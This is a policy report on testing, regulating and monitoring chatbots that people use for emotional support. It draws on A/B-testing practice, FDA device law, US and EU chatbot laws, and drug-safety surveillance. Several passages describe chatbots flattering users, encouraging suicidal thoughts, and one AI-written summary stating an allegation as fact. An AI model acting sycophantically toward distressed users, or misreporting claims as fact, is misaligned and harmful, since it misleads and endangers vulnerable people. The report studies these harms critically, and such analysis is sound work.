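The promise to block launches matters most. It is also the hardest to check, because the public can't see that OpenAI has cancelled a release unless the company announces it. The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

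### Harm hidden in an average

Even a good measure of wellbeing can miss harm to a small group if the company looks only at the average. Suppose a new version raises wellbeing by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale for 99 per cent of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 1 per cent. The average change is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 10, or about +0.1, so the version passes even though 100,000 people in a test of 10 million are much worse off.

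LinkedIn's risk score has the same problem, which the company partly corrects. The score multiplies the relative change in a metric among affected users by the share of users affected and the share of traffic that would get the new version. Suppose that one fault raises failed replies by 1 per cent for everyone, while another raises them by 50 per cent for 0.15 per cent of users. At the 10 per cent step, the first scores 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.001 and the second 0.5 × 0.0015 × 0.1 = 0.000075, so the milder fault scores about 13 times as high. To avoid this, LinkedIn sets a minimum value for the share of users affected. With a minimum of 10 per cent, the second fault would score 0.005, five times as high as the first. How well the score protects a small group therefore depends on the minimum, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

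The more direct remedy is to report results by subgroup. In 2017 Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android, and most of the volunteers who sent comments liked it. Engagement rose among the users who created or edited documents, only about 30 per cent of the total, but fell among the rest, who only read them. The team then redesigned the feature.

Microsoft divided people by what they did during the test, which is risky because an easier editing view could turn readers into editors, and the "editors" in the two versions might then not be comparable. A chatbot company should instead define its groups from information it had before the test, such as whether someone had often used the chatbot after midnight in the previous month. It would have to choose the groups deliberately, since nobody will find harm to people with psychosis in results divided only by country and type of phone.

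### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdback is a random group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. LinkedIn sometimes holds back about 5 per cent of users for more than a month.

The best argument for holdbacks comes from Facebook. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the rules that push down clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, so a one-month test would have suggested that the rules were bad for business. After two years they were less active.

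Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues report the views of experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions at two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. This is good evidence about viewing and subscriptions, but weak evidence about loneliness or false beliefs. The experts also listed changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are more likely, and flattery resembles clickbait in that people respond to it at once and may regret it later.

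A company could give its chatbot a warmer voice for 99 per cent of users and withhold it from the other 1 per cent for six months. At the start and end of that period, it would ask random samples of both groups about loneliness, sleep and time with friends. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise chatbots for wellbeing, similarly proposes voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. The company would also need to contact people who had stopped using the chatbot, because those who remain may be the ones it suited.

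The old version has to stay available and unchanged, apart from updates that both groups receive. Keeping it unchanged takes some care. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared tests of GPT-5 from August and October 2025, run through the same developer interface, and found that the balance of the model's good and bad behaviour had reversed.

A holdback can also keep people on the more dangerous version. If OpenAI had kept 1 per cent of users on the sycophantic GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, it would have learned something valuable by leaving those users at greater risk. A holdback therefore needs its own condition for ending early.

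### Experiments without consent

People who join a clinical trial agree to it first, but people in an A/B test usually don't know they are in one and may have agreed only by accepting the terms of service. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts nearly 700,000 users saw, to find out whether this affected the emotions in their own posts. When the results appeared in 2014, many people were angry that the company had tried to alter users' moods without asking.

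Defenders of A/B tests usually argue that launching without a test is also an experiment, but a larger and less informative one. If a new version harms 1 user in 10,000, a test on 5 million people harms about 500 of them. Releasing it to 500 million people at once harms about 50,000, and without a comparison group the company may never find out why.

This reply is persuasive for a change the company would otherwise release to everyone, provided the test measures the harm and a bad result would stop the launch. The April 2025 test did not meet those conditions. It exposed people to a sycophantic model and gave OpenAI a reason to release it.

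The reply also doesn't justify giving people a version that the company expects to be worse. Microsoft once made Bing's search results less relevant for some users to see how they would react, and those users gradually came back less often. Poor search results are a nuisance, but a deliberately sycophantic chatbot could do serious harm to someone who is becoming manic. Researchers can instead recruit consenting participants to study the effects of sycophancy, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

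Testing only on volunteers would solve the consent problem but give less reliable results. Microsoft's volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and people who send comments use its products more actively than those who don't. Someone in crisis is unlikely to sign up to test a chatbot. A reasonable compromise would be to tell all users that the company runs such tests, let them opt out, and ask permission before testing any change that it has reason to think could harm them.

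## Medical device rules and the chatbots they leave out

A software company doesn't need outside approval for the next step of a canary release. Medical device law gives a regulator the power to withhold approval, demand trials before release, and order a product off the market. In the United States, however, whether a product counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so the law doesn't cover most of the chatbots that people in distress use.

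### How US law decides what is a device

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease, or to affect the body by means that are not mainly chemical. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a background paper for the agency's outside advisers, applies this definition to mental health software. Such software falls into three groups:

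- **Not a device.** In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease.
- **A device that the FDA leaves alone.** One example is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition when they feel anxious. The FDA considers the risk too low to justify enforcing the rules.
- **A device that the FDA regulates.** Software that delivers behavioural therapy for a named disorder belongs here.

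The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its maker's statements, its design and its distribution, so a disclaimer alone doesn't determine it. If a company writes "not a medical product" in a chatbot's terms of service but advertises the chatbot to people who search for depression treatment, the advertisements are evidence that the company intends it for medical use.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, gives examples of what does and doesn't count as a wellness claim. A claim to reduce stress or improve sleep counts, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder does not. Some wellness claims can mention a disorder. For example, an app that tracks sleep and exercise may say that these habits, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

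The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even to check whether they are devices. It also warns that coverage by this policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### Routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices need no review before sale, and the others usually go through one of three types of review.

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker must show |
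|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the existing one |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | The FDA's controls are enough to make this new type of device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |

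A successful De Novo application creates a category that later makers can enter through a 510(k). The first authorised therapy chatbot could therefore set the standard for later ones, which might only have to match its evidence, even if that evidence were weak. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the FDA's advisers that the agency had already authorised a computer game for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder that had little effect on most symptoms.

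The FDA can add special controls, conditions that apply to one type of device, for moderate-risk devices. The controls for existing behavioural therapy software cover clinical trials, software testing, hazard analysis and labelling. The FDA could set a maximum rate of missed suicidal messages for a chatbot, but it has not yet done so.

After release, the maker must also report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning about them, and within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm, it can order the maker to stop distributing it and to tell people to stop using it. It can then order a recall. Most recalls are voluntary, but if a company refused to roll back a dangerous therapy chatbot, the FDA could force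 it to.

### Approving updates in advance

Device makers normally need new permission from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get that permission in advance. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without applying again.

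Suppose the maker of a therapy chatbot expects to improve the software that detects suicidal messages. Its plan for future changes could allow any new detector that misses at most 5 of 1,000 test messages written by clinicians, but not a longer memory for the chatbot or use by teenagers. A detector that passed the test could then reach patients within days, while giving the chatbot a longer memory would require another review.

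Such a plan would help when models change faster than anyone can run a trial, but it would catch only the faults its tests measure. If OpenAI had submitted its April 2025 release tests as such a plan, the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have passed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy.

### The November 2025 meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. ChatGPT is one of those tools, so it was outside the meeting's focus.

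The committee instead considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults 22 and over who had major depression and were not in therapy. The imagined patient was tearful at times, had repeatedly refused therapy, and was willing to try software at home. The FDA then asked what would change if the maker offered the chatbot more widely, as it might in a staged rollout.

| Proposed use | The committee's view |
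|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but needs robust trials and strong monitoring |
| Over the counter, for adults already diagnosed | Conceivable only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, with the chatbot diagnosing and treating depression | Much riskier, because current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal patients |
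| Over the counter, for several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest proposal for adults, needing a very high standard of evidence |
| For people aged 21 and under | On prescription only, with continuous clinician oversight and large trials in that age group |

Committee members wanted trials to use a stronger comparison group than the waiting list in the Therabot study. They also wanted as few exclusions as possible, since that study had left out the most severely ill. Trials would measure daily functioning as well as scores on a depression questionnaire, and report how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. Testing would begin with clinicians overseeing the chatbot and proceed in steps.

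The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that independent investigators should run long, high-quality trials of any version that operates without a clinician. After release, the committee wanted makers to track symptoms, overuse and any shift away from the intended use, and to give doctors and patients a clear way to report adverse events.

This is sensible advice, but the summaries contain no minimum number of patients, no minimum length of follow-up and no rate of harm that should end a release. A company could follow all of the advice and still run a trial too small or too short to be useful.

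### Can drift be left to monitoring?

Drift is a change in a device's performance after testing, either because someone altered the model or the people using it changed. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA had to deal with drift before authorising a chatbot. He said the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially with the FDA's limited staff.

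Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, argued that developers should keep testing their own chatbots while the FDA audits how they do it, because models change too quickly for the agency to do the testing. Two speakers from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers direct access for testing.

Abrams is right that waiting until after approval is risky. Nobody can measure drift before it happens, but the FDA can test a company's ability to detect it. Before approval, the FDA could give the company a deliberately worsened version of the chatbot and see whether the monitoring system raises an alarm. If 92 per cent of replies normally meet clinicians' standards and the FDA wants the system to catch a fall to 90 per cent, the test would need about 3,200 conversations for each version, according to the usual sample-size formula. A company that planned to check 100 conversations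 a month would fail.

Jacobson's proposal could work after approval, as long as the auditors can see the raw results and run their own tests. If they see only the company's summary, they will have trouble spotting a harm the company chose not to measure.

Abrams also worried that companies would use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against lawsuits. The concern is most plausible for premarket approval, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that such approval blocks many claims under state law. Clearance through a 510(k) generally gives much less protection.

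### What the FDA did in 2026

The January guidance loosened the rules for some low-risk products, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy*. A pilot programme called TEMPO went further. It exempts selected devices from some pre-sale requirements while their makers collect data from patients through Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*).

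Moen (2026) reports in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page from an app company, that depression and anxiety together form one of the pilot's four clinical areas and that devices must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. A purpose-built chatbot might qualify, but these terms would not cover someone using ChatGPT without a clinician.

On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes its two proposed scales for judging risk: how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

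A single conversation can move along both scales. A chatbot gives information when it explains what lithium does, but it directs a dangerous action if it then tells a patient to stop taking the drug. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA would assess conversations over several realistic turns for this reason. The FDA would also count unnecessary escalation as a fault, so a maker could not pass by having its chatbot send every sad user to an emergency department.

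The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this, arguing that a trial tests one version on one group of people months before launch, while monitoring continues as the product changes. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, notes that the FDA has accepted the idea in principle for other devices but has been reluctant to use it, and that some of the proposed post-release controls might need new legal powers.

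Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward is reasonable for harms too rare for an ordinary trial to find. It is a poor choice for emotional reliance, because a month-long trial can detect that before release. If the FDA accepts less evidence, it should also limit how many patients can use the chatbot until the first monitoring results arrive.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices leaves open which functions count as devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also doesn't settle what should happen when a device relies on another company's model and that company changes it, though the FDA asked whether contracts or technical controls could help. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the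 FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 authorisations by September 2026, and Moen found no generative AI products for mental health among them. There were still none in late November. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation for faster review, but GAO points out that the designation doesn't guarantee authorisation.

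Other areas of medicine also have almost no generative AI regulated as a device. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a narrow tool that clinicians supervise, in December 2025. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote after the August paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may differ on what counts as a generative AI device, because UpDoc puts a conversational interface on a fixed medical protocol.

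### The UK and the European Union

Whether British and EU device rules cover a chatbot depends on the purpose its maker intends. The EU determines that purpose from the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The US definition also lets regulators consider a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a chatbot whose maker says nothing about treatment may be easier to regulate in the United States, at least in principle.

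The EU regulates software that qualifies as a medical device more strictly than Great Britain does. In the EU, an independent assessor normally has to examine the software before sale if its output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Great Britain still uses older classification rules, which let makers self-certify much of their standalone software. Both require makers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious ones sooner.

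### One conversation, two labels

Suppose two apps from different companies, Anchor and Meadow, run the same model with the same instructions. A woman tells each app that she has cried every morning for a month and no longer answers her friends' calls. Each app asks how she is sleeping, suggests that she call one friend tomorrow, and asks the next evening whether she did.

Anchor's maker sells it as a treatment for major depression. That makes it a medical device, so the maker would need FDA authorisation, almost certainly with a clinical trial. Meadow's maker says it "helps you manage stress and stay connected". Those are wellness claims, so Meadow can go on sale immediately, without FDA authorisation.

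The FDA has some grounds for challenging Meadow. If the app gives every new user a depression questionnaire, its design is evidence of a medical purpose. Also, the wellness guidance covers only low-risk products, and one test of low risk is whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type. Once the FDA regulated Anchor, it could argue that Meadow was no longer low-risk.

That argument has a gap, because the low-risk test governs only which products the FDA chooses to leave alone. Software that meets the 2016 exclusion is not a device, however risky it is. Congress let the FDA regulate some other kinds of excluded software if they are likely to cause serious harm, but not wellness software. The FDA would therefore have to prove that Meadow's real purpose was related to a disease in order to regulate it.

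Suppose the shared model seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. About two of Anchor's 20,000 patients would be harmed, and its maker would have to report any such case it learned of. About 200 of Meadow's 2 million users would be harmed, but device law would require no reports. Anchor would therefore have the worse official safety record, despite having better evidence and harming fewer people.

### Should the boundary stay?

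A boundary based on claims has advantages. Companies can know before launch which rules apply, and the FDA does not have to review every product that people find comforting. If use alone made something a device, a search engine or a self-help book could become one. Claims also affect behaviour, because someone who believes an app treats depression may stop looking for a doctor.

Defenders add that regulation could remove help that people value. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025) objects to bringing useful wellness apps under the FDA's broad powers. At the November meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, said that well-designed apps of this kind carried little risk and that existing rules already dealt with it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the FDA to exclude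 from its new framework software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device.

The case against leaving these chatbots out of device rules starts with how people use them. Data & Society, a research institute, reports in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that language models regularly function as mental health tools, which complicates the idea of intended use. Zuckerman said at the meeting that a user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis while the app's label stays the same.

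Some critics would apply existing law more aggressively. An article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) argues that if ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, lacks safeguards against people seeking medical advice, that is a design choice and therefore evidence of intended use. In April, the American Medical Association asked Congress to make device status depend on what the technology does, so that companies could no longer avoid regulation by denying a medical purpose (*AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*).

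The Petrie-Flom argument seems too broad, because it could make almost any open-ended chatbot a medical device for any use its maker failed to block. But the critics are right about incentives. A company that runs a trial and advertises the result takes on years of regulation, while a competitor with the same product can avoid it by not making such claims.

The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. It makes sense to require proof of benefit only from companies that claim one, but much less sense to require only those companies to look for harm, since Meadow's users are in as much danger as Anchor's. A duty to monitor and report harm could instead depend on how many people use a chatbot for emotional support, whatever its maker calls it.

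### Laws that apply outside device regulation

Several governments have begun to regulate chatbots without treating them as medical devices. The table compares the US laws as enacted in 2025 and the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Measure | Requires testing before release? | Requires reports? | Power to halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No | Yearly counts of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Injured users can ask a court for an order |
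| New York, companion law | No | No | The attorney general can ask a court for an order |
| Illinois, limits on AI therapy | No | No | Bans AI therapy outright, with fines |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | No | One-off answers from seven companies | Not through the inquiry itself |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models and high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Yes |

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That could include a general-purpose chatbot with a memory. Since January 2026, operators have needed a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours. An injured user can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

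The yearly reports will be hard to interpret. The law requires them to give the number of times a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service, but not the number of users it had or crises it missed. If two chatbots each have 10,000 users who need a referral, and one detects 9,000 of them while the other detects 5,000, the worse chatbot will appear to have fewer users in crisis.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a person. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The penalties give companies a reason to have a procedure, but the law doesn't require them to show that it works.

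Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It therefore appears to ban Anchor from treating patients by itself without restricting Meadow, so it seems to share the weakness of the federal boundary despite being stricter.

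In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The companies must answer, but the orders don't require them to run new tests. The agency can separately sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices and ask a court to stop them.

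**The EU AI Act** is the only measure in the table that combines testing, incident reports and a direct power to halt. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor performance after release and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and within 10 if someone dies. Therapy chatbots that need an independent assessment under device law count as high-risk. Most general-purpose chatbots do not, so the maker's stated purpose matters here too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties, to as late as August 2028 for medical devices.

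Since August 2025, separate duties have applied to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their makers say they are for. Developers must test these models, reduce any risks large enough to affect society as a whole, and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall. It could use these powers on the model behind ChatGPT, even though OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy. But developers can report only the incidents they know about, and they can rarely tell from their own records that a user has died.

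## Drug safety surveillance after approval

Drug companies, like chatbot companies, rarely see what happens to the people who use their products. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects and search them for patterns. This catches some harms that trials miss, but it works badly when the suspected side effect is also a symptom of the illness, as suicidal thoughts are in depression.

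### Spontaneous reporting

Spontaneous reporting means people send in reports of suspected side effects on their own initiative. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has worked this way since 1964. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs it, and anyone can file a report, according to the government page *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014).

In the United States, patients and clinicians can report adverse events to the FDA, and manufacturers must forward the reports they receive. In March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System to replace seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year. The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that companies' reporting duties did not change.

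One report seldom proves anything, because the person might have fallen ill anyway. Analysts instead look for disproportionality, meaning that one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. These invented numbers show how:

| | Reports of suicidal thoughts | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

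Suicidal thoughts account for 40 of the 1,000 reports about drug X (4 per cent) and 2,000 of the 200,000 reports about all other drugs (1 per cent). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. Drug X easily meets a common rule for identifying a signal, which is a ratio of 2 or more, with at least three reports and chance an unlikely explanation.

The table doesn't include how many people took drug X, so the ratio of 4 doesn't show that the drug makes people four times as likely to have suicidal thoughts. The ratio would be the same whether 100,000 people took it, for a reported rate of 4 in 10,000, or 10 million did, for a reported rate of 4 in a million.

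The ratio can also change even when the harm stays the same. Suppose the manufacturer adds a coating that prevents nausea, and 500 nausea reports disappear. Suicidal thoughts now make up 40 of the remaining 500 reports, so the ratio doubles from 4 to 8, although they are no more common among patients than before. And if a bad batch doubled the rate of every side effect, the ratio would stay at 4.

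The results also depend on which drugs are compared. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 962 reports about esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that other drugs have not relieved. A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, was 24 for suicidal thoughts and 5.75 for suicide. But these ratios compared esketamine with every other drug in the database, and people with severe depression are more often suicidal than people taking, for example, antibiotics. When the analysts compared esketamine with venlafaxine, another antidepressant, the signal for suicide disappeared but the one for suicidal thoughts remained.

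### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. Omachonu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the studies between 82 and 98 per cent. At those rates, 40 reports could represent anywhere from about 220 to 2,000 reactions. Doctors often don't report a reaction unless they are certain the drug caused it. In psychiatry, they may also attribute a new symptom to the illness, and patients may be too ashamed to mention it.

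Publicity changes the fraction of harms that people report, so regulators can't reliably follow the trend in harm by counting reports. Suppose a drug harms 1,000 people every month and 6 per cent of them report it, which makes 60 reports. If 18 per cent report it after a front-page story, the regulator receives 180 reports, even though the drug still harms 1,000 people a month.

Disproportionality doesn't correct for this, because publicity mainly increases reports of the event in the news. If reports linking drug X to suicidal thoughts tripled to 120 and nothing else changed, the drug's ratio for that event would rise from 4 to about 11.

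The accounts of chatbot harm sent to the Human Line Project may show a similar distortion. Morrin and colleagues found dates of onset in 86 of the 185 accounts, mostly between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, so the timing is suspicious. But the support group started collecting accounts that August, when the preceding months were fresh in people's minds. It stopped in early February 2026, and some people who became ill that winter may not yet have recognised what was happening. The accounts alone can't separate these explanations, but OpenAI's records of who had which version could help.

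### Active surveillance

In active surveillance, researchers search the health records of a known population without waiting for anyone to suspect a drug. The FDA's Sentinel System does this with insurance claims and medical records. If the records show that 50,000 people started drug X and 100 of them went to hospital after a suicide attempt within 90 days, the rate is 1 in 500, a figure that spontaneous reports can't provide.

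Active surveillance is also better suited to slow harms. About a quarter of people treated with antipsychotics have tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that can take months or years to develop. By then, the patient and doctor may not connect it with the drug. Emotional reliance on a chatbot could be just as hard to trace to its cause.

The searches of psychiatric records at Vanderbilt and in Denmark were a step toward active surveillance. Both covered a known number of patients, but they could find chatbot use only where staff had written it down. Hospitals have no record of chatbot use comparable to a pharmacy's record of every prescription it fills. Proper active surveillance would mean linking chatbot accounts to health records, with users' consent.

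Even an accurate rate can mislead about cause. Suppose doctors give a drug only to severely depressed teenagers, 4 per cent of whom would attempt suicide within a year without it. The drug halves this to 2 per cent. Among mildly depressed teenagers, who don't get the drug, 1 per cent attempt suicide. The attempt rate is then twice as high among those taking the drug, even though it prevented half the attempts they would have made. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment also affects the outcome.

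### Antidepressants and suicidal young people

Antidepressants are the closest precedent for chatbots that people use when they are in distress. If a 15-year-old becomes suicidal two weeks after starting an antidepressant, either the drug or the depression could be responsible, and a thousand similar reports wouldn't show which.

Randomised trials could test whether antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts or behaviour in young people, because chance decided who got the drug. The trials had recorded suicidal events inconsistently, so the FDA had experts from Columbia University reclassify them without knowing who had taken the drug, according to *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020). The agency then pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4 per cent of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2 per cent of those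 on a placebo (relative risk 1.95, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). No one in the trials died by suicide.

A rise from 2 to 4 per cent means one more suicidal young person for every 50 treated. Detecting a rise of that size takes about 1,140 participants per group. The trials averaged about 180 participants, so a typical trial had little chance of finding it alone.

When GlaxoSmithKline's reviewers read the adverse event reports from its trials of paroxetine in children, they found suicide-related events in 3.4 per cent of patients on the drug and 0.9 per cent of those on placebo. The depression rating scales also included questions about suicide, but the answers showed no difference between the two groups. A chatbot company that relied on a wellbeing questionnaire could miss a harm in the same way.

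In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants. It later extended the warning to young adults, after adult trials showed an increased risk in people under 25 and a lower risk in older people.

Whether the warning itself did harm is still disputed. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and used the 11 they judged well enough designed. They concluded that young people received less mental health care after the warnings, and that suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs increased. According to Patient Care Online (2024), Soumerai argues that such sudden and simultaneous changes are not a coincidence, and wants the FDA to move the warning to the routine list or remove it.

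Spielmans and colleagues had already criticized several earlier studies that made this case. An influential 2007 study attributed a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004 to the warning, but the warning came only in October 2004. Another used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts, and antidepressant use had changed by less than one percentage point during the study period. Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, praise this critique but note that its own conclusions also rest mostly on correlations. Goodman chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning.

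Researchers also disagree about what the trials measured. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, objects to counting suicidal thoughts and attempts together, because most people who think about suicide never attempt it. Spielmans and colleagues reply that suicidal thoughts predict attempts among adolescents. They add that the absence of deaths is only modestly reassuring, since most of the trials excluded actively suicidal patients and gave the others regular attention.

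The trial result is better supported than either side's account of the warning's effects, because the warning reached every American doctor at about the same time and left no comparison group. It was meant to make doctors watch young patients more closely, but according to HMP Global Learning Network, Soumerai and colleagues found only one study of whether doctors did so.

Britain has nevertheless decided to make its warnings more prominent. In October 2026 the MHRA (2026) announced a boxed warning in antidepressant leaflets and a card for patients, and said it did not aim to discourage use of the drugs. A warning on chatbots could also drive some people away from help. A regulator could introduce such a warning in a few regions first and measure the effects, for the same reasons that a company should release a new version in stages.

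### Incident databases and press reports

No regulator runs an equivalent of Yellow Card for general-purpose chatbots, so much of the evidence comes from volunteers and the news. The AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor collect press reports of harm from AI.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that were not about individual cases, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of being suicidal.

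The number of matches in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

AI writes the summaries in the OECD's monitor, and at least one presents an allegation as fact. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* describes eight lawsuits alleging that the chatbot's responses contributed to suicides and mental health crises, but the explanation underneath states that the responses "have directly contributed to these harms".

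Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles for which they could code an outcome. Only one of the 61 relied mainly on police or medical records, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. Four of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation.

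These figures describe news coverage better than they describe harm from chatbots. The percentages count articles, so a death covered by ten outlets counts ten times as much as a death covered by one. Lawsuits appeared in 42 of the 45 articles with information about legal action, which suggests that cases often became news because a family sued. Chung and colleagues searched only for articles in English and French, verified none of the events and had no denominator for calculating rates.

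Suicide was the outcome in 8 of the review's 10 articles about Character.AI and 27 of its 49 about ChatGPT, which gives a proportional reporting ratio of 1.45. But all ten Character.AI articles were about minors, and the press rarely covers a harmed minor who survives. Of the 21 articles about minors in which the severity of the harm was known, 19 described a death. The ratio could therefore reflect the users' ages and editors' choices even if the products do not differ.

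Press reports can still reveal a kind of harm that nobody was looking for. One well-documented case, such as that of the man who set out for New York to meet a chatbot persona, is enough to justify checking for others.

### Who would report

A chatbot scheme would need reports from several kinds of source, because each covers different cases. Among first-hand accounts sent to the Human Line Project, 12 of 95 concerned people under 18, compared with 1 of 90 from relatives, friends and others. Character.AI appeared in 13 of the first-hand accounts and 2 of the others. Minors were the subject of 7 per cent of all the project's accounts but 30 per cent of the articles in the press review.

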